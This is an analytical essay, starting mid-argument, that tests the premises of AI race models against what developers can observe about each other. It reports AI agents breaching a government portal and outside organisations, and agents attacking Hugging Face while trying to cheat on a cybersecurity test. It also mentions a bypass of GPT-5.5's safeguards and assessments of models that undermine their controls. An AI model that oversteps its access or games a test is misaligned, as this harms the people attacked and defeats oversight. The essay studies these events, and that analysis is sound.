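That only partly supports the premise. In the 2013 model, a developer needs to know where it stands relative to its rivals, and it can know that without knowing what any AI model can do in absolute terms. If a flaw in a test inflates two developers' results tenfold, the ratio between them is still right. Cheating may distort the comparison, because one AI model may cheat more than another. But developers also know how much computing power they have and how their last release compared with the competition. Each has a rough estimate of its own capability, which puts it somewhere between no information and private information, a position that none of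 the 2013 model's three cases describes.

### Safety effort

Rivals know least about each other's safety work, since they can't buy it and try it out. They depend largely on what developers choose to report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September. A rival can't tell from a growth rate how large the effort is. Workweeks also count only people's work, and OpenAI's researchers now hand a growing amount of work to AI agents. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September.

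Outside testers can check part of what a developer does. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what is relevant. It is also hard to establish how a developer trains its models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* finds that OpenAI describes some of the ways it acquires training data but leaves the exact methods unclear.

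Even a government tester may see only part of a developer's safety work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

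In the 2013 model, developers choose their safety levels at the same time. This partly fits a situation where safety effort is hidden, because a developer can't respond to a choice it doesn't see. But in equilibrium each developer also correctly predicts how much safety its rivals will choose, and real developers have little evidence for checking such a prediction.

### Slowing down, and how late the news comes

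Outsiders can't easily tell a developer that has deliberately slowed down from one that has run into technical trouble, because both release fewer models. Power use may not fall during a slowdown, since chips no longer used for training can serve customers. Rivals therefore rely mainly on announcements, as they did when OpenAI and Anthropic described their pauses in the summer of 2026. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to announce a pause even if it hasn't paused.

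Incidents give a rough idea of how long a company's conduct can remain unknown to outsiders. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Hugging Face was attacked from July 11 to 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

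These delays don't carry over directly to a developer that secretly speeds up. OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done in Australia, but managers who order a burst of speed know about it at once. OpenAI then took another month to report the breach, which is closer to the lag in the models. That month probably understates the lag, because a company that is breaking an agreement has a strong reason never to report it. The known cases also leave out any that nobody has discovered or disclosed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If the lawsuit makes company records public, rivals may learn more, but long after the events.

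The incidents also count against a premise in Fudenberg and Koh's model with a lag, that a system creates no danger until it becomes public. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as internal agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A system can therefore create danger before rivals know that its developer has it.

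### Evaluators, auditors and inspectors

In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block them, but it can ask METR to remove some kinds of information, including details of model architecture. That exception could help with pacing, because METR can report on Anthropic's conduct without revealing the company's designs to rivals.

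Anthropic's earlier choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is easier to criticise because the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*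 describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps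 its own safety commitments. Apollo may publicly explain what it couldn't examine, so readers can tell whether it found no problem or couldn't check.

An evaluator shortens the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if it reports before the developer releases the system. If Apollo started in mid-November and reported only after four months, rivals would hear from it in mid-March 2027, and they could learn more by buying access to any model OpenAI had released by then. To detect a burst of speed, rivals would need frequent reports on how fast a developer is advancing, and none of OpenAI's four assignments is meant to provide them. METR is well placed to make such reports because it works inside both companies and could measure them in the same way.

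Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI better. Evaluators might have to measure whether developers comply, which they could do by checking each developer's score. But if log-perplexity were the only measure, a developer could stay within the limit and still advance a long way, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

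Under the White House accord, an external auditor also assesses whether a company's safety controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Rivals would learn the result only if someone published it. They might also struggle to compare companies, because the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

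Rival states are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside their laboratories. They could instead monitor each other's computing power, for example by letting inspectors count chips or by keeping tamper-proof records of large training runs. AI Prospects proposes structured transparency, in which states verify agreed facts without seeing sensitive details. It expects this to become practical only after AI has made provably secure software quick to produce, because states must trust the software that does the checking. Records of computing power would also be a less reliable measure of progress if algorithms improved quickly, and Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rapid series of basic advances in training as soon as 2027.

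| Arrangement | Progress by early December 2026 | Unreleased capability | Safety effort | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers have access | Yes, if METR publishes it | Yes | Possibly, if METR reports often |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements announced in November | Partly | Partly | Only in the training run that METR studies |
| Auditors under the accord | Due by December 31 | No | Yes, but they report to the board | No |
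| Checks on computing power between states | Proposed | Only a rough guide | No | Large training runs only |

### Which premise fits

Public information is a reasonable premise for released models. For unreleased models, it fits better to assume that information starts private and becomes public after a lag, because a company can use a system internally before selling it. Both premises come from how AI companies work, although neither allows for a developer's uncertainty about its own models. Safety effort fits a game in which no developer sees the others' choices. For a decision to slow down, the closest match is the delayed detection in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, but that model doesn't allow for false news that a developer has stopped, which could occur in practice.

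A developer faces all of these conditions at once, so no single premise describes its position, and it may not know which premise applies. AI Prospects gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. A developer with a similarly undetected intruder would believe its capability was private when one rival already knew it.

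The 2013 model shows how dangerous that mistake could be. Suppose A, with a capability of 0.8, thinks information is private and chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.4 when µ and enmity are both 1. B, with a capability of 0.5, has secretly learned A's capability and can work out A's safety level and score. B wins by choosing a safety level just below 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster about 90 percent. The chance would have been 60 percent if both capabilities had been private and 70 percent if both had been public.

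## What a model shows when its premises are assumed

No race model matches AI developers exactly, and several of the models' premises are assumed without argument, but the models can still be useful. A physicist who ignores air resistance can predict how a stone will fall, though not how a feather will. Economists and philosophers have long argued about when a false assumption undermines a model, and race models do better on some of their tests than on others.

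### Judging a model by its predictions

The most lenient test of a model's premises comes from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, which argues that economists should judge a theory by the accuracy of its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. Expert billiard players don't solve equations before a shot, but someone who assumed that they did would predict their shots well. By this test, a model may assume that AI companies compute an equilibrium, even though none does, so long as they act as if they did.

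The defence works only if the models make predictions that someone can check. A single race either ends in disaster or doesn't, so nobody can check a 67 percent chance of disaster against it. That leaves predictions about conduct. The 2013 model with private information implies that more capable developers take more precautions, but companies don't publish comparable figures on their safety work. The payoff table for A and B implies that neither would ever slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026, which looks like a failed prediction. A defender of the table could answer that the companies lost little by pausing, or that the attack on Hugging Face had made OpenAI more afraid of its own systems. Either answer may be right, but outsiders can't see the companies' payoffs, so a defender can nearly always find payoffs that fit what the companies did.

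Gan's claim that the White House accord will not slow the labs is about as close as these models come to a dated prediction about named companies. Checking it would require each lab's research share before and after September 29, 2026, which the labs don't publish. Even a confirmed result would prove little, because most people would expect a voluntary accord with no speed limit to have no effect on speed, whether or not they believed the labs were competing for a prize.

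In *Rights and wrongs of economic modelling*, the philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki (2018) explains why nobody who gives policy advice can entirely drop prediction as a test of models. Advice has the form "if you want X, do Z", and it is only worth following if there is some reason to expect X to come after Z. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that groups building AI merge, and anyone who takes that advice is relying on a prediction that fewer developers would mean less danger.

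### Whether the model's world could be real

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden proposes a test of models that doesn't depend on forecasting. The more easily a model's imaginary world could have been real, the more confidently readers can draw conclusions from it about the real world.

One of Sugden's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two kinds sit on a grid, and a player moves any coin if too few of its neighbours, for example less than a third, are of its own kind. Even this mild rule, which lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind, tends to split the grid into sharply separate areas. Real cities are not grids, but they show the same pattern, and many people have mild preferences of this sort. It is therefore credible that these preferences cause some of the segregation in cities.

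Sugden's test requires an observable cause, an observable effect, and a model in which the cause produces the effect. For race models, the cause is rivalry between AI developers, which is easy to observe. The effect is harder to find. Anthropic stopped promising to pause when it lacks a significant lead, which is perhaps the clearest public case of a developer loosening a safety commitment because of its rivals. Nobody has observed a race that ended in catastrophe. The test therefore gives some support to the claim that competition weakens precautions, but much less to any numerical estimate of the resulting danger.

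Sugden also wants a model's assumptions to fit together. If a modeller makes people very capable in one respect and ignorant in another for no apparent reason, readers may suspect that the modeller picked the assumptions to get the result. The 2013 model's no-information case has this problem to some degree. Its developers know nothing about their own capability, yet they know µ, the number of rivals, everyone's enmity and exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are more believable because they can slow down and speed up in response to each other, as real companies can, although they also know the hazard exactly, which no real company does.

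Sugden accepts arbitrary details in a model. A novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman can make him 48 and put him in Ipswich. Similarly, developers' capabilities must follow some distribution, and a uniform one is acceptable if nothing important depends on that choice. A reader can check by trying a different distribution.

### Which premises carry the result

In *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), the economist Dani Rodrik returns to a test from his 2015 book *Economics Rules*. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the model's conclusion, and only critical assumptions have to be close to the truth. Rodrik accepts that an assumption can be critical for one question and not for another. Mäki retells the book's cigarette example. Someone who wrongly assumes perfect competition may still predict quite well how a tax will change the price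 of cigarettes, but the same mistake would spoil a prediction of how price controls would change the supply.

In a race model, the test can be applied to the claim that more developers mean more danger. In the no-information case of the 2013 model, each developer's safety is µ/(*en*), which falls as the number of developers, *n*, rises. With µ and enmity, *e*, both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent with two developers to 80 percent with five.

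That formula assumes that every unit of safety costs the same amount of speed. Suppose instead that the first precautions are cheap and the last ones expensive, so that the score is *c* − *s*² rather than *c* − *s*. A safety cut of ε now raises the score by about 2*s*ε instead of ε. Balancing the gain from the cut against the loss, as before, gives

2*s*² = µ/(*en*)

With two developers, *s* is still 0.5. With five, it is about 0.32, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 68 percent instead of to 80. (This is a new calculation, not one that Armstrong and colleagues made.) Adding developers still raises the risk, so the straight-line tradeoff is not critical to that conclusion, but it is critical to the size of the increase.

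If safety doesn't slow development at all, every developer takes full precautions, however many rivals it has. The same happens in this version of the model if enmity is zero. The result therefore depends on both the tradeoff between safety and speed and the prize, though the particular formulas may have been chosen for convenience.

Gan runs similar checks on the claim that the contest for the prize explains most of the extra risk from racing. In the baseline, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Lengthening the full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months hardly changes that figure. Lowering the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 percent reduces it to 69 percent, and the average over the two orders of removal drops from 65 to 44 percent, so the disregard for other labs' losses then explains more of the gap than the contest does. The conclusion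 about what mainly drives the race therefore depends more on the assumed 75 percent risk than on whether takeoff lasts 18 or 36 months.

### When more developers make a race safer

The third premise, about information, can reverse the effect that adding developers has on the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance for two to five developers at an enmity of 1, calculated from the 2013 formulas.

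| Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 5.3% → 16.7% | 18.7% → 38.5% |
| 10 | 0% → 0% | 1.3% → 0.5% | 9.7% → 21.9% |

With public information, extra developers always add danger, because they narrow the gap between the best two developers, and the leader's safety depends on that gap. The average gap shrinks from µ/3 to µ/6. Armstrong and colleagues say that extra teams strictly increase the danger with no information too. That is slightly too strong, since the risk stays at zero as long as µ is at least *en*.

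With private information, adding developers raises the risk in one way and lowers it in another. At an enmity of 1, a developer takes full precautions only if its capability is at least *n*, the number of developers, so the threshold rises from 2 to 5 when there are five developers instead of two. But the most capable developer wins, so there is a risk only if every developer falls below the threshold, and for any given threshold that is less likely with more developers.

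Five developers are safer than two once µ passes about 7.3. At µ = 10, two developers both fall below 2 in 4 percent of races, and the average risk in those races is one third, for an overall risk of 1.3 percent. Five developers all fall below 5 in about 3 percent of races, with an average risk of one sixth in those races, for an overall risk of 0.5 percent. At µ = 5, all five are certain to fall below 5, so the overall risk is one sixth.

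Armstrong and colleagues noticed this exception but still favour encouraging groups to merge. They write that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to make sure the divided teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

The exception also depends on the 2013 model's assumption that each new developer arrives with its own randomly drawn capability. A larger field therefore tends to have a stronger winner. At µ = 10, the most capable of two developers has an average capability of 6.7, and the most capable of five has 8.3. Splitting an existing company in two would not have that effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model something closer to a split, in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and find that it raises the danger.

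Gan adds labs that each have their own computing power, and tries two assumptions about the danger they create. One holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given pace. With more labs, each then bears a smaller share of the harm its own speed causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in the maximum of 95 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. Oddly, this assumption implies that adding a fourth lab makes the other three labs' projects less dangerous. Gan uses the assumption to isolate the labs' incentives, not to estimate what a real new lab would do.

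Under the other assumption, each lab has a fixed hazard. Each lab's incentive to hurry is then strongest when there are three labs and weakens as more join. In a larger field each lab is less likely to win, so the business it would keep whether or not it won makes up more of what it would lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formula, a lab in a field of five has the same incentive to hurry as a lab in a field of two. Total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, because there are more dangerous projects, but Gan found this by computing those cases and doesn't claim that it always holds.

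| Model | What one more developer means | Effect on each developer | Effect on total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 model, public information | Another random draw of capability | The leader usually has a smaller lead and takes less care | Rises |
| 2013 model, private information | Another random draw of capability | Takes less care unless it is strong enough for full precautions | Rises or falls, depending on µ |
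| Gan, total hazard fixed | Another lab, with every project less dangerous | Races harder, up to the limit | Rises until labs reach the limit |
| Gan, hazard fixed per lab | Another equally dangerous project | May race less hard | Rises in the cases computed |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A smaller slice of the same resources for each firm | Puts more of its slice into speed | Rises |

A competition authority ruling on a merger between two labs would need more than this table's result for "fewer developers". It would also need to know whether the merged lab would keep both labs' computing power and whether it would run one dangerous project or two.

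### Agreement between models that share a premise

Robustness analysis checks whether a result survives when a modeller changes the assumptions. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, a 2010 paper by the philosophers Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, defends the practice by comparing it to measuring one thing by several independent methods. If a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both show 20 degrees, a fault in either is an unlikely explanation. Similarly, if models with different convenient assumptions give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one of those assumptions. Their earlier draft, *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007), concludes that critics then can't dismiss the result just because one of the assumptions is false.

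Replacing *s* with *s*² was a small robustness analysis, and the claim about numbers held. The 2013 finding on information is less robust, because it can reverse when luck is added to the race.

Sugden's reservation about robustness analysis is that it compares models only with other models, which still have to be connected to the world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that a model helps people reason from assumptions to conclusions, and that robustness analysis shows whether that reasoning is reliable. Their reply is fair but modest. Robustness analysis of race models can make a reader more confident that danger follows from rivalry, costly safety and a shared disaster, but not that AI development has those features.

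Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued the point more forcefully in 2011. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), a reply by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, lists two of their arguments, one of which is that models are rarely independent in the way the method requires. Models that share a core assumption can't confirm it by agreeing, just as two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree and both be wrong. Harris's *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) likewise concludes that the 2010 defence needs a kind of independence that models can't have.

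This objection largely succeeds against race models. Every model in the table includes a disaster that harms all developers, a reward for getting ahead, and a conflict between speed and safety. The 2013 model and Gan's also leave out ways a real newcomer could help, such as publishing safety research that its rivals use or offering customers a safer product to switch to. Either could reverse the result, and varying the other assumptions would not reveal this.

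Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also argue that a robust result doesn't identify a causal mechanism. The table supports this too. In the 2013 model with public information, extra developers add danger by narrowing the leader's margin. In Gan's model they do so by giving each lab more rivals to beat, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model by dividing resources. These mechanisms call for different policies. For example, stopping a weak newcomer would achieve very little if the danger comes from a narrow margin.

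An experiment would provide more independent evidence than another model. Fernández Domingos and Han had people play their race game in pairs. Running the same game with groups of five would show whether people take more risks against more rivals, though it couldn't show whether AI companies do.

### From thought experiment to policy advice

A model with weak premises does little harm while everyone treats it as a thought experiment. In *Chameleons*, the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a chameleon when people apply its conclusions to the real world without enough criticism, despite its dubious links to that world. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes an earlier version of the paper on how this starts. Someone builds a "bookshelf model" whose terms seem to relate to the real world and whose assumptions are not quite unrealistic enough to dismiss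 out of hand. Others then cite the conclusion without the assumptions. If anyone objects, defenders can say that all models are unrealistic, or that nobody has yet disproved the conclusion.

Armstrong and colleagues say they assume that skimping on safety makes disaster more likely, and they end by suggesting that their model "may be of use in planning and regulating" AI. Both statements are reasonable. But it would be misleading for an official to cite them as having shown that fewer AI companies are safer without mentioning µ or what each team knows about itself and the others.

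Numbers that rest on assumptions can also be mistaken for measurements. Gan's tables start from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk and include figures as exact as 53.6 percent. Gan clearly labels them as illustrative, but someone who saw only the 53.6 percent might reasonably infer from its precision that it had been measured.

Mäki's remedy is model commentary, an account of what the model is about, what it is for and how uncertain it is. Rodrik agrees that economists often neglect this. Mäki repeats Rodrik's example of free-market supporters in the 1980s and 1990s, who relied on market models without saying that the models apply only where certain legal, social and political institutions exist. The results in post-Soviet Russia were disastrous. In Gan's abstract, the commentary on the accord is only the phrase "in the model", which a writer could easily leave out of a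 headline.

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to Pfleiderer's proposal that economists filter out models with dubious assumptions in advance, and would rather test the models against data. That is good advice for models of inflation or banking, where there are decades of records, but there are no records of finished races to advanced AI. Researchers could still test parts of a race model, such as how much time safety checks add to a release, but examining the premises is nearly the only check available for the model as a whole.

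### One story, several games

People often describe the AI race with a story rather than a model. In the story, two developers each want to be first, safety takes time, and neither trusts the other to wait. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people are too quick to treat this situation as an arms race. It could also be a suicide race, in which reaching the goal destroys everyone, including the winner.

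The example with developers A and B can produce either game. The table below varies only the chance that a hasty winner causes a disaster.

| Chance of disaster if a hasty developer wins | Payoff from haste against a careful rival (care gives 50) | Payoff from haste against a hasty rival (care gives 0) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | Trust dilemma |
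| 100% | 0 | 0 | Suicide race |

The 30 percent row is the original example. At 60 percent, a developer rushes only if it expects its rival to rush. At 100 percent, a developer can never gain anything by rushing, so one that does has either misjudged the danger or doesn't care about it. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at 50 percent. A listener can't tell from the story about rivals and mistrust whether the real number is above or below that.

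Modellers can best answer critics by granting that they assumed the premises and arguing that the model is still useful, because people can use it to work out which quantity to measure or change. Two officials who disagree about whether a pause could hold might argue for a long time about human nature. With the table in front of them, they could discover that one puts the risk at 30 percent and the other at 60. Rodrik values economic models partly because they let people agree on what they disagree about.

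Some of the results on chip taxes and hidden progress are useful even to readers who don't believe that the models describe the AI industry in full. Jensen and colleagues give a government a reason to measure how safety and performance respond to computing power before it taxes chips. Fudenberg and Koh single out the lag before rivals see a developer's progress.

The reply does assume that the model contains the right quantities. If the main danger were the theft of a developer's AI system, for instance, a precise estimate of how much haste adds to the risk would be a distraction. People also have to be able to measure the quantities. Under the 2013 formulas, a government that wanted to know whether five secretive developers are safer than two would have to find out whether µ is above or below 7.3. Armstrong and colleagues define µ by comparing the spread of developers' capabilities with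 the speed they could gain by dropping all precautions, but they offer no way to measure either.
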